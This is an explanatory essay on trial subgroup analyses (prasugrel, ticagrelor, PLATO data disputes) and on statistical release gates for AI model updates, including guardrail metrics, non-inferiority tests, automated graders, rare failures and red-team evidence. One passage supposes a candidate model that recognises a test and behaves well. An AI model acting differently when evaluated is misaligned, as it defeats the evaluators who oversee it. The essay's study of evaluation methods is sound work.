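Trusting a subgroup reversal that arose by chance can do harm for decades. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin after a TIA in which the drug seemed not to help women. Only 179 of the 585 patients were women. The FDA approved aspirin for this use only in men, and did not include women until 1998.

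### Between the total and the subgroup

Peto usually advises giving little weight to subgroup results and applying the trial's overall proportional effect to each patient's own risk. A drug that prevents 16% of events lowers a 20% risk by 3.2 percentage points and a 5% risk by 0.8. A patient with a 5% risk may reasonably decide that the benefit is too small to justify the side effects. Doctors can identify such patients without relying on a noisy subgroup result.

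This works well for a single effect whose size varies with risk. It is less safe for drugs like prasugrel, whose benefit and harm depend on different things. A patient's risk of bleeding in the brain can be high even if their risk of another heart attack is ordinary.

Brophy and Gelman, in *Rethinking approaches to analysis of global randomised controlled trials*, a 2025 editorial in The BMJ, recommend a statistical compromise called partial pooling. Analysts who pool all the data completely assume that the drug works equally well in every country, while those who analyse the US alone throw away most of the evidence. A partially pooled estimate lies between the two. In a simple version, the estimate for a subgroup is

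$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\hat{\theta}_{\text{subgroup}} + (1-w)\,\hat{\theta}_{\text{overall}}, \qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

where the estimates are logarithms of hazard ratios, $s$ is the subgroup's standard error, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effects between countries. For the US in PLATO, $s$ is about 0.16. If $\tau$ is 0.1, the best estimate of the US hazard ratio is about 0.94, a small benefit. If $\tau$ is 0.2, it is about 1.08, a small harm. Partial pooling therefore doesn't remove the disagreement about the US, but it shows that the answer depends on how much ticagrelor's effect really varies from place to place.

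Brophy and Gelman's own model, which estimates variation from the data, gives a hazard ratio of 0.90 for the whole trial, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.10. They conclude that ticagrelor's benefit needed confirmation, especially in the US, where nobody has run a second trial.

### Tests of a subgroup finding

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019) tells regulators how to decide whether a subgroup finding is credible. They should mainly consider two things:

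- **Biological plausibility** means that doctors or pharmacologists had reason to expect a difference in that direction, ideally before they saw the results.
- **Replication** means that the same difference appears in independent data, such as a second trial.

A statistical test for interaction can help by checking whether the drug's effect differs between the subgroup and everyone else. This is more useful than checking whether the effect is significant in the subgroup alone. However, interaction tests often miss differences that matter, because most trials are only large enough to measure the overall effect. The agency therefore recommends a significance level looser than 5% and warns against relying on the test alone.

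Peto complains that regulators pay far too much attention to subgroups. The European agency considers it unacceptable to assume, without checking, that a drug works equally well in all important subgroups. When a drug clearly works overall, the agency treats a worse result in a subgroup as potentially credible if the finding is either plausible or replicated. It doesn't let a company dismiss a warning sign just because there was only one trial. When the overall balance of benefit and risk is unconvincing and someone wants to limit the drug to patients who seem to do better, the agency usually expects both plausibility and replication, along with strong evidence of benefit in those patients.

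Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, turned similar ideas into a questionnaire called ICEMAN. For a single trial, it has five main questions:

1. Did the investigators correctly predict the direction of the difference?
2. Did earlier evidence support it?
3. Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation?
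4. Did they test only a few possible differences, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If they divided patients by a continuous measure, such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs?

The question about the interaction test uses p-value thresholds of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005, and counts no more than the other questions. The user then rates the finding's credibility from very low (a probability below 25% that the difference is real) to high (above 75%). Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary and that they don't yet know how well the ratings predict replication.

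Both tools are useful for comparing the FDA's decisions, although they appeared years later. Some of the p-values below are approximate, calculated from the published rates and confidence intervals.

| | Prasugrel after a stroke or TIA | Ticagrelor in the US | Ticagrelor with high-dose aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible in advance | Yes for bleeding, no for clots | No clear reason | No trial had tested it |
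| Interaction test | About 0.005 for strokes | 0.045 across regions, about 0.009 for the US against the rest | About 0.04 within the US |
| Independent replication | None in TRITON-TIMI 38 itself | No second US trial | Similar pattern elsewhere, but in the same trial |

The prasugrel finding is the most credible of the three, though it is less solid than the contraindication might suggest. A stronger drug could easily cause more bleeding in a brain already damaged by a stroke. But the stroke rate on prasugrel was 6.5%, and bleeding accounted for only 2.3 percentage points of that. Clots caused the other 4.2 points, compared with 1.2% on clopidogrel, and a drug that prevents clots should not increase those strokes. If the subgroup had about 260 patients on each drug, the comparison rests on roughly 17 strokes against 3, so some of the apparent harm may well have been chance.

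Sources also disagree about whether the investigators had planned this analysis. *TRITON and Beyond* reports that they specified some subgroups before seeing the results, while RxFiles calls the analysis post hoc. Relias Media's *A Better Antiplatelet Drug?* quotes the investigators as saying that they did extensive subgroup analyses because the drug had benefits but also increased bleeding. They may have listed the subgroup in advance without predicting harm in it. The European agency doesn't treat merely listing a factor as a sign of particular interest in it, but it also doesn't dismiss a finding of harm just because it was unplanned.

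A fairly strong interaction test supports the US result for ticagrelor, but little other evidence does. Nobody had a good reason to expect the drug to fail in one country, and if the country mattered, it was presumably because patients or care differed there.

High-dose aspirin is a possible difference of that kind, but the evidence for it is weak too. Lloyd Klein, a cardiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told Doshi that no prospective trial had tested the idea when AstraZeneca proposed it, though *Review of the Ticagrelor Trials Evidence Base* describes the aspirin analysis as prespecified. The analysis has a more basic problem. It used the aspirin dose patients took during the trial, which doctors could change after treatment began, for example if a patient started bleeding, so patients on high and low doses may have differed in other ways. ICEMAN may not apply to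 factors measured after randomisation, and the European agency generally advises against using them to define subgroups.

### Doubts about the rest of PLATO

All of these tests depend on the trial's data being sound. Critics of PLATO argue instead that the US result was right and the favourable results from elsewhere were wrong. AstraZeneca monitored most of the trial sites itself. In the four countries where only outside companies monitored the sites (Georgia, Israel, Russia and the US), ticagrelor did worse than clopidogrel.

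That pattern is suspicious, but small countries often produce reversals. If PLATO's patients had been evenly divided among its 43 countries and the drug had worked equally well in all of them, results in about 12 would still have gone against it. The obvious check is to compare all the sites AstraZeneca monitored with all those it did not. Doshi found no such comparison in the statistical paper the investigators cite in their defence. Its lead author, Kevin Carroll, had been AstraZeneca's chief statistician. He told Doshi that the comparison made "absolutely no sense" and that he no longer had a financial interest in the company when he submitted the paper.

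Doshi also used FDA records to examine how a central committee had classified patients' outcomes. Doctors at the trial sites reported heart attacks in 504 patients on ticagrelor and 548 on clopidogrel. After the committee's review, the ticagrelor figure was unchanged, but the clopidogrel figure had risen to 593. This increased the apparent reduction in heart attacks with ticagrelor from about 8% to 15%. The committee was not supposed to know which drug each patient was taking. A review can legitimately find events that local doctors missed, but it is odd that the net increase was entirely in the clopidogrel group.

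The published paper also reported fewer deaths than an internal company report, 905 compared with 983. Of the 78 missing deaths, 33 happened after the follow-up period and 45 became known after patients had withdrawn consent. The New England Journal of Medicine, which published the trial, did not dispute the omission but was unsure whether to correct such an old paper.

The trial's leaders, Lars Wallentin and Robert Harrington, had answered earlier criticism many times, accusing their critics of cherry-picking and ignoring basic statistics. They wrote that there was no reason to think the choice of monitoring company had affected the results. The US Department of Justice investigated the trial and closed the case in 2014, and later said the allegations "lacked sufficient merit". Wallentin and Harrington did not respond to Doshi's questions in 2024, and AstraZeneca had nothing to add.

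In January 2025, Swedish researchers Erik Grönqvist and Jonathan Siverskog replied to Doshi's article, defending ticagrelor with evidence from outside the PLATO trial (Uppsala University, *Natural experimental evidence supports the real-world effectiveness of ticagrelor*, 2025). If ticagrelor does work well in ordinary practice, problems with the trial's records matter less for patients.

Later randomised trials are less favourable to ticagrelor. In a mostly Japanese trial that AstraZeneca funded, 9.0% of patients on ticagrelor had a primary event, compared with 6.3% on clopidogrel. Brophy and Gelman cite this and two other trials that found no benefit, one of which Brophy helped to run. Eric Bates, who co-wrote the US guidelines that recommend ticagrelor, also wants them reconsidered. But he accepts PLATO's result and thinks care has improved since then, leaving fewer events for a stronger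 drug to prevent.

The dispute widened in June 2025, when BMJ Group announced that a second investigation had found serious misreporting in platelet studies that supported ticagrelor's approval. Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca faces new allegations over trial data for blood thinner Brilinta* reports that AstraZeneca replied that it was confident in the integrity of the trials. This doesn't establish that PLATO's main result was wrong, but it makes the missing US trial look like a more serious omission than it did in 2011.

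### How sure a regulator needs to be

A regulator doesn't have to be certain that a subgroup finding is true before excluding the group. Suppose the drug does $H$ units of harm per patient if the finding is true and $B$ units of good if it is false. Excluding the group is better on average when the probability $p$ that the finding is true satisfies

$$p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

For prasugrel after a stroke, $H$ is about 6.7 bad outcomes per 100 patients. If these patients responded like everyone else in the trial, they would avoid about 2.2 deaths, heart attacks or strokes per 100 and have 0.6 more major bleeds, so $B$ would be about 1.6. The contraindication is worthwhile if the chance that the harm is real exceeds about 20%. This calculation wrongly treats all bad outcomes as equal, but with a threshold this low, even a finding that ICEMAN would rate as having low credibility could justify the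 FDA's decision.

In deciding whether to ban ticagrelor in the US, the drug's possible harm was 2.4 events per 100 patients and its possible benefit was 1.9. The break-even probability is about 44%, more than twice as high. On the evidence available in 2011, reasonable people could have disagreed about whether the harm was that likely. The warning about aspirin needed much less certainty because it did not deny anyone the drug, and lowering a patient's aspirin dose has little downside.

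By the same reasoning, restricting aspirin for women was a poor decision. The trial gave no strong evidence that aspirin harmed women, so $H$ was small, while the benefit they might have missed was large.

### What an exclusion needs

When it works, excluding the harmed group is better than either approving the drug for everyone or refusing it. If 100,000 patients like those in TRITON-TIMI 38 took prasugrel instead of clopidogrel, about 2,200 fewer would die of cardiovascular causes or have a heart attack or stroke, and about 600 more would have major bleeding. Refusing the drug would lose that benefit. Approving it for everyone would cause about 250 additional bad outcomes among the roughly 3,800 patients with an earlier stroke or TIA. Excluding those patients would avoid these outcomes and keep the benefit for everyone else.

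The exclusion depends on identifying the group before treatment starts. Doctors can ask about an earlier stroke or find it in a medical record, but they will miss some cases. TIA symptoms pass quickly and some people never report them, and a patient having a heart attack may be unable to give a full history. An exclusion would be useless if the trial had found harm in people who could be identified only after treatment, such as those who turned out to bleed easily.

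Prescribers must also follow the label. If a fifth of patients with an earlier stroke or TIA still got prasugrel, about 50 of the 250 additional bad outcomes would remain. Guidelines can reinforce the label, and RxFiles notes that Canada's 2012 guidelines also recommended against prasugrel for these patients.

Because the subgroup is so small, prasugrel would do more good than harm overall even if every doctor ignored the contraindication. That would not be true of a larger subgroup. Suppose a drug causes 6.7 bad outcomes per 100 patients in a subgroup that makes up 40% of patients, and prevents 2 per 100 in everyone else. The drug would do more good than harm only if doctors withheld it from at least 55% of that subgroup, so a regulator would need good evidence that doctors would follow the contraindication before approving it.

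The restriction on ticagrelor is harder to enforce than the one on prasugrel. It required US doctors to change a common habit, since more than half of the American patients in PLATO had taken high-dose aspirin. It also depends on patients, who can buy more aspirin without a prescription.

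## Guardrail metrics in online experiments and the error rates of many gates

Drug regulators weigh a bad subgroup result case by case. Online companies make release decisions too often for that, so some follow a written rule. At Spotify, a product change must improve at least one measure without seriously harming any on a protected list. An AI developer could apply almost the same rule to a new model. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) explain the rule and calculate how often it leads to the wrong decision in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*.

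### The Spotify rule

Spotify tries out a change in an A/B test, and the rule recommends a release only if the results meet four conditions:

- At least one success metric, which the team hoped to improve, is significantly better.
- Every guardrail metric, which the team wants to protect, is significantly non-inferior. The data must show that any loss is smaller than the non-inferiority margin.
- No metric is significantly worse. This condition covers the success and guardrail metrics and some extra "deterioration metrics", such as the share of users whose app crashes.
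- No quality test finds a fault in the experiment itself, such as groups of the wrong size.

A team testing a change meant to increase music listening might make podcast listening a guardrail, in case the change only moves people from podcasts to music. For a language model, coding performance could be a success metric and performance in crisis conversations a guardrail.

No gain in music can make up for a loss of podcast listening beyond the margin, so the choice of margin matters a lot. In *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, Schultzberg argues that choosing the margin improves decisions more than the statistical test does, because the team must state how much of one thing it would give up for another. He also reports that guardrails trigger rollbacks in 42% of Spotify's experiments.

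Spotify advises teams to define guardrails before the experiment, because a team that waits for the results will explain away every regression. Google's repeated finding that its safety losses were false positives or "not egregious" may be correct each time, but it is the kind of explanation this advice is meant to prevent. The rule still produces only a recommendation, and Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, a blog summary of the paper, acknowledges that it won't suit every decision, such as one that depends on factors outside the experiment.

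### Which error rates need correcting

A release rule can lead a team to ship a change it should have blocked (a false positive) or block one it should have shipped (a false negative). Statisticians call the highest acceptable rates of these errors α and β, and call 1 − β the power. Common choices are 5% for α and 10% or 20% for β.

Schultzberg and colleagues show that the usual correction for running many tests, making each one stricter, is needed for success metrics but not for guardrails. One improved success metric is enough to meet the first condition, so a useless change with five independent success metrics, each tested at the 5% level, has a 23% chance of appearing to improve at least one. Dividing α by the number of success metrics, so that each is tested at 1% in this example, corrects for this.

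Guardrails differ because a change must pass all of them. Suppose a change truly damages one guardrail by more than its margin. It can ship only if that guardrail's test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other guardrails there are. Each test can therefore keep the full 5% error rate.

Adding guardrails raises the overall rate of false negatives. If each of ten independent guardrails has 80% power, a harmless change passes all ten less than 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide β among the $G$ guardrails and the success condition, so that each test needs a power of $1-\beta/(G+1)$. With five guardrails and an overall β of 20%, each test needs about 97% power.

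In a simulation with five success metrics, five guardrails and a change that really was good, the full rule shipped the change 26% of the time without corrections when all the metrics were independent. It did so 32% of the time with only the usual correction for false positives, and 86% of the time with the paper's recommended corrections.

Software can easily apply the wrong correction. *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, can adjust for multiple testing across every pair of models and every part of a benchmark. This adjustment suits someone looking for any difference worth reporting, but a developer who used it to look for regressions would find fewer of them with each domain added.

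### Two burdens of proof

The second and third conditions of the Spotify rule put the burden of proof on opposite sides. A non-inferiority test blocks a change unless the data show that it is not worse by more than the margin. A deterioration test blocks a change only if the data show that it is worse. If $\hat{D}$ is the measured change in a score, SE its standard error and $\delta$ the margin, then at the 5% level a change passes when

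- non-inferiority test: $\hat{D} - 1.645\,\text{SE} > -\delta$
- deterioration test: $\hat{D} + 1.645\,\text{SE} > 0$

A larger standard error makes the non-inferiority test harder to pass and the deterioration test easier to pass. The table shows this effect for a model that gives a safe response to 96% of prompts in one domain. A harmful update lowers that rate to 92%, which doubles the failures, while a harmless update leaves it at 96%. The margin is two percentage points, and each model is tested on a separate set of prompts. The figures are approximate, especially for 100 prompts.

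| Prompts per model | Harmful update passes deterioration test | Harmful update passes non-inferiority test | Harmless update passes deterioration test | Harmless update passes non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 1% | 95% | 18% |
| 400 | 23% | 0.2% | 95% | 42% |
| 1,645 | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | 95% | 90% |

The two tests nearly agree when there is plenty of data, but with 100 prompts the deterioration test lets through two-thirds of harmful updates and the non-inferiority test blocks four-fifths of harmless ones. A developer eager to launch has the best chance under a deterioration test by running a small test or none at all, whereas a non-inferiority test gives that developer a reason to collect more data. OpenAI relied on the deterioration test's easier burden of proof when it defended lower scores for GPT-5.3 Instant by citing low statistical significance.

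*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) shows that blocking an update only on significant evidence of excessive harm can work badly when there are many domains. In a simulation with 32 domains and 512 test examples in each, an update improved 31 domains but lowered the score in the other by 2.2 points, exceeding the 2-point limit. This rule released the update in 99.7% of trials, while a non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%.

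The loss was only just over the limit, so it would be hard to detect with almost any test, and the first rule would catch a larger loss more often. But that rule also released the harmful update more often as domains were added, up from 92.7% of the time with a single domain. The increase came from the usual correction for multiple testing, which split the 5% error rate across 32 tests and so required much stronger evidence of harm in each.

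The non-inferiority rule often rejected good updates when domains had few examples. An update that was safe and slightly better in all 32 domains passed only 24% of the time with 512 examples per domain and almost never with 128. With 2,048, it always passed. Zhang and colleagues also trained small networks to read handwritten digits and treated each digit as a domain. Their candidates were slightly more accurate on average than the old network, but all of them failed because each digit had only about 36 test images. Their cautious method would have needed more than 6,600 images per digit just to bring the uncertainty below their three-point limit.

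Spotify uses both tests partly for practical reasons. A deterioration test needs no margin, so inexperienced teams can start with one, and Schultzberg says almost all teams move to non-inferiority tests within a year. Using both also catches real losses that fall within a generous margin. With 200,000 prompts per model, a deterioration test would detect a fall from 96% to 95.8% about 94% of the time, while a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin would pass it. A developer with that much data needs to decide in advance whether such a small loss should stop a release.

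Airbnb's compromise, according to InfoQ (2021), is to escalate an experiment if an important metric falls by more than a threshold, and to require a standard error below, for example, 0.8 times that threshold. A team therefore can't pass by collecting too little data. At exactly that standard error, the threshold check would catch a true loss of twice the threshold about 89% of the time and pass a change with no effect equally often. A third check escalates any statistically significant loss, however small, in especially sensitive metrics such as revenue.

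### Twenty gates

If a harmless update passes each of 20 independent gates with probability 95%, it passes all of them with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Chance reversals are common in drug trials with many subgroups for the same reason. To pass all 20 gates 95% of the time, the update would have to pass each one about 99.7% of the time.

With deterioration tests at the 5% level, more data can't solve this, because a harmless update fails each test 5% of the time at any sample size. The developer would have to demand stronger evidence of harm, and would then miss more real regressions. With non-inferiority tests, the developer can keep α at 5% and buy a higher pass rate with more prompts. If both models give safe responses at a rate $p$, the number of prompts needed for each model is

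$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $q$. For a 96% safe-response rate, a two-point margin, a 5% one-sided error rate and 90% power, this gives

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2 \times 2 \times 0.96 \times 0.04}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}645$$

A developer who used 1,645 prompts for each of 20 independent gates would pass a harmless update only 12% of the time, since $0.9^{20}$ is about 0.12. Splitting the 10% miss rate over the 20 gates leaves 0.5% for each. This raises the second $z$ value to 2.576 and the number of prompts per gate to about 3,420, roughly double, or 68,400 per model. Automated tests can run on this scale, but if clinicians took two minutes to grade each response, they would need 2,280 hours for one model.

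The margin matters even more than the number of gates. Halving it from two points to one quadruples the number of prompts needed, but even a two-point margin allows failures to rise by half, from 4% to 6%. The formula also assumes that the two models are equally good. If the new model's true pass rate is 97%, a single gate has 90% power with about 640 prompts. If it is 95%, which is still within the margin, the gate needs about 7,360. Updates that slightly improve the protected domain are therefore more likely to pass than updates that leave it unchanged.

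Teams at Spotify sometimes leave a metric off the list of guardrails because it would need too large a sample, but still consider it when deciding whether to ship. Schultzberg and colleagues object that this only makes the risk harder to manage. An AI laboratory could have the same problem if it kept a noisy safety test out of its formal gates but discussed the result at the launch meeting.

These error rates apply to one candidate tested once. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer with 100 harmful candidates who released any that passed an ordinary 5% test. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3%. Developers build many versions of a model, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 update, so they should either pick one before the final test or correct for the number they try. After a failure, a repaired model needs fresh test data or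 a retesting plan that the developer set in advance.

### Paired prompts and correlated domains

The figure of 1,645 assumes that each model gets different prompts. Giving both models the same ones usually makes the comparison more precise, as using the same patients did for Fibresolve. The variance of the difference between models $A$ and $B$ is

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

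so the more their results move together, the fewer prompts the gate needs. Suppose both models fail 4% of prompts. If half of each model's failures are on prompts that the other also fails, the models disagree on 4% of prompts and the gate needs about 860. If three-quarters of the failures are shared, it needs about 430.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that pairing typically cuts the variance by about half, which would lower the requirement from 1,645 prompts to about 820. Wang's data came from tests with correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the reduction on safety tests could differ.

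Correlation between domains also makes a harmless update more likely to pass every gate. If all 20 gates passed or failed together, a harmless update would pass the whole set 95% of the time instead of 36%. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 32 domains and 512 examples, sharing random variation across domains raised the pass rate of a safe update from 24% to 96% without changing the protection against harmful updates.

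The relevant correlation is between the tests' random errors. Scores in two domains may both depend on a model's general ability, but if the domains use different prompts, the luck of drawing easy or hard ones is still mostly independent. A developer with separate test sets should therefore expect a figure closer to 36% than to 95%, unless a shared grader makes errors that affect many domains at once.

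Correlation within a domain, by contrast, makes a test less informative. Developers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that fails one version is likely to fail others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction, the design effect $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the gate would need about 3,130 prompts instead of 1,645. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this correlation by resampling whole questions, along with all their paraphrases, to estimate uncertainty.

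### Repeated sampling

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Wang separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of prompts. For the difference between two models on $n$ prompts with $K$ answers each, the variance is roughly

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{data}}+\frac{V_{\text{prediction}}}{K}\right)$$

Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the second term, prediction noise. This can still help a lot, because Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger term once the prompts are paired. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models normally have to differ by 11 points for the result to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

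Sampling more answers per prompt reduces the number of prompts needed but increases computing. If prediction noise has twice the variance of data noise, sampling ten answers per prompt instead of one lets a developer use 60% fewer prompts but requires four times as many answers in total. This is worthwhile when specialists have to write the prompts, as they often do for crisis conversations.

Safety results also vary from one answer to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 answers to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and labelled each prompt by the majority result. A single answer matched that label 92.5% of the time, and three answers matched it 95% of the time. A majority label is a poor basis for a gate because a model that answers a prompt dangerously nine times out of 20 still counts as safe on it. The average failure rate is closer to what users experience.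 *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of answers from another small model even with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero.

### Automated graders

Tests with thousands of answers usually need a language model as the grader, and adding more test prompts doesn't cancel out the grader's mistakes. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three graders judge 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than they should have been. Using three graders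 and three versions of the grading prompt roughly halved the error, at nine times the cost.

A no-regression rule is less affected by this than an absolute floor, because errors that affect both models equally cancel out. Errors can remain if the grader prefers one model's style, or if the developer updates the grader between the two tests. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of several models as essay graders, and none of the five pairs of versions passed its test of equivalence. A developer should therefore regrade the old model's answers with the same grader version it uses for the new model's.

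For an absolute floor, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct the pass mark with a small set of answers that people have also labelled. These labels show how often the grader flags bad answers (the true positive rate, TPR) and acceptable ones (the false positive rate, FPR). If the highest acceptable failure rate is $r$, a model exactly at the limit should have a flagged share of

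$$\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,r$$

Suppose the limit on a model's failure rate is 6%, and the grader flags 90% of bad answers and 5% of acceptable ones. A model at the limit would have 10.1% of its answers flagged. Feng and colleagues set the pass mark below that figure to allow for uncertainty, including uncertainty about the grader. With 10,000 graded answers but only 250 human labels, 50 of them for bad answers, the pass mark drops to about 7.6%. A model with a true failure rate of 4% would have about 8.4% of its answers flagged and would usually fail. With ten times as many human labels, the pass mark would be about 9.2% and the same model would usually pass. Once a test has thousands of automated grades, adding human labels can help more than adding prompts.

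### Failures too rare to sample

A clean test result has a simple interpretation. If a model fails at a true rate $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for a small $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in $n$ trials can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about $3/n$. Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, where a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The table shows her calculations of how often an unsafe model would get a perfect score, and the number of trials without a failure needed to rule out each failure rate.

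| True failure rate | Perfect score on 520 prompts | Perfect score on 2,100 prompts | Perfect score on 100,000 prompts | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Almost never | Almost never | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Almost never | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | Almost never | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% | 300,000 |

The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts. Such tests are adequate for detecting failures that happen once in 100 conversations, but a perfect score is almost no evidence against a failure that happens once in 100,000. A model with that failure rate would still fail about 1,000 times in 100 million conversations. Bad answers about recipes would matter little at that rate, but even one answer that gave someone working instructions for a weapon could be catastrophic.

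Comparing two models is even harder, because a developer would need about 2.6 million prompts per model to detect an increase from 1 to 2 failures per 100,000 prompts with 90% power. In a test set of ordinary size, both models would almost always show zero failures of this kind, so a no-regression rule would miss the increase.

Harder prompts can help by making failures more common. Suppose a failure that occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000 in ordinary use occurs at a rate of 1 in 100 on a harder test set. Then 300 trials without a failure would rule out a rate that high, but only if the developer knew that the same 1,000-fold increase applied to the new model. Kaur points out that without some such link between test and use, a perfect score puts no limit on the failure rate in real conversations.

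A skilled attacker can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, a team of testers would break 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If that team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to give equally strong evidence on whether a failure rate was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. But a campaign of 100 prompts, each building on the last, counts as one trial. The developer also has to measure the team's success rate on a model known to be dangerous, and the result would be less informative if the candidate recognised the test and behaved well.

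A release gate for the rarest and worst failures therefore has to use evidence other than a count of failures. Developers' frameworks do this with capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. If a model can't help build a weapon even when it complies with the request, the developer doesn't need to know whether it would comply once in a million conversations or once in a billion.

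## Arguments for judging the total and for judging each domain

A large enough test can measure how much worse a new model is in crisis conversations and how much better it is at everything else, but not whether the gains justify the loss. Some people would release any model whose total benefit exceeds its total harm. Others think certain losses should stop a release, however large the gains. Philosophers and economists have long argued about this choice, and companies that run self-driving cars face it whenever they update their software.

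### What blocking a release costs

Blocking a better model also harms people. While the developer holds back the hypothetical update, users have 5.09 million more ordinary failures per 100 million conversations than they would with it. Some of those failures may be serious. A new model that is worse with suicidal users may be better at recognising a heart attack, and a gate on crisis conversations would then leave some people with worse advice in an emergency. These harms are easy to overlook because the old model was already causing them.

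Although a gate only delays the gains until the developer fixes the fault, the length of the delay doesn't affect whether waiting or releasing immediately does more harm. If the repair takes four weeks, an immediate release exposes people in crisis to the worse model for four weeks, and a delay denies everyone else the better model for the same four weeks.

A better reply is that blocking a release gives the developer a strong reason to make the repair at all. OpenAI shipped GPT-5.2 Instant with a much lower score on hateful content, and the model's successor recovered only a small part of the loss.

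### Harsanyi's argument for the average

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known theoretical case for judging the total. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he criticised the philosopher John Rawls, but both men started from the same thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, abilities or position. Harsanyi thought a rational person would choose the rules with the highest expected welfare. For someone with an equal chance of being anybody, that is the average welfare of everyone.

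Harsanyi also had a more formal argument, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain with a simple example about two people. A version for chatbots could go as follows. Ann and Bob each need a good answer, and a developer chooses between two policies:

- **Together:** a coin toss decides whether both get a good answer or neither does.
- **Apart:** a coin toss decides which one of them gets a good answer.

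Each person has a 50% chance of a good answer under either policy, so neither has a reason to prefer one. Harsanyi assumed a principle called ex-ante Pareto, which implies that two uncertain prospects are equally good overall if they are equally good for every person. He also assumed that the moral value $V$ of an uncertain prospect is its expected value. If $V$ is zero when neither gets a good answer, then

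$$\tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{both}) = \tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{Ann only}) + \tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{Bob only})$$

and so $V(\text{both}) = V(\text{Ann only}) + V(\text{Bob only})$. The value of helping both people is the sum of the values of helping each.

Someone who cares about how benefits are distributed can reject the claim that the policies are equally good, because "apart" always leaves one person better off than the other and "together" never does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but deny it when they are uncertain.

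Even if the argument works, it supports adding up people's welfare rather than test scores. One death may outweigh an enormous number of coding errors, so Harsanyi's theorem supports a total weighted by harm but not an average weighted by traffic. There is also a standard dispute about whether the numbers in the theorem measure well-being at all.

In a passage quoted in a Pomona College handout, Rawls objected that people behind the veil of ignorance would have no objective grounds for assuming an equal chance of being anybody. This objection is weaker for a release decision because developers can estimate how many of their users are in a crisis, although they know much less about how much harm a bad reply does.

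Harsanyi argued mainly against the maximin principle, under which people should choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. He imagined a New Yorker with a dull, badly paid job offer at home and an excellent one in Chicago that would require a flight. Since the plane could crash, the New Yorker would have to take the dull job under maximin, however unlikely a crash is. A no-regression rule without a margin is almost as rigid. His objection is weaker against a rule with a margin, which doesn't require the worst failure to be impossible.

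### The old model as a baseline

Suppose two developers each have a new model that scores 88 in crisis conversations, but the first developer's old model scored 96 and the second's scored 80. A no-regression rule blocks the first release and allows the second, although the two new models would treat a person in crisis equally well. It is hard to see why a product's history should matter so much to someone using it for the first time.

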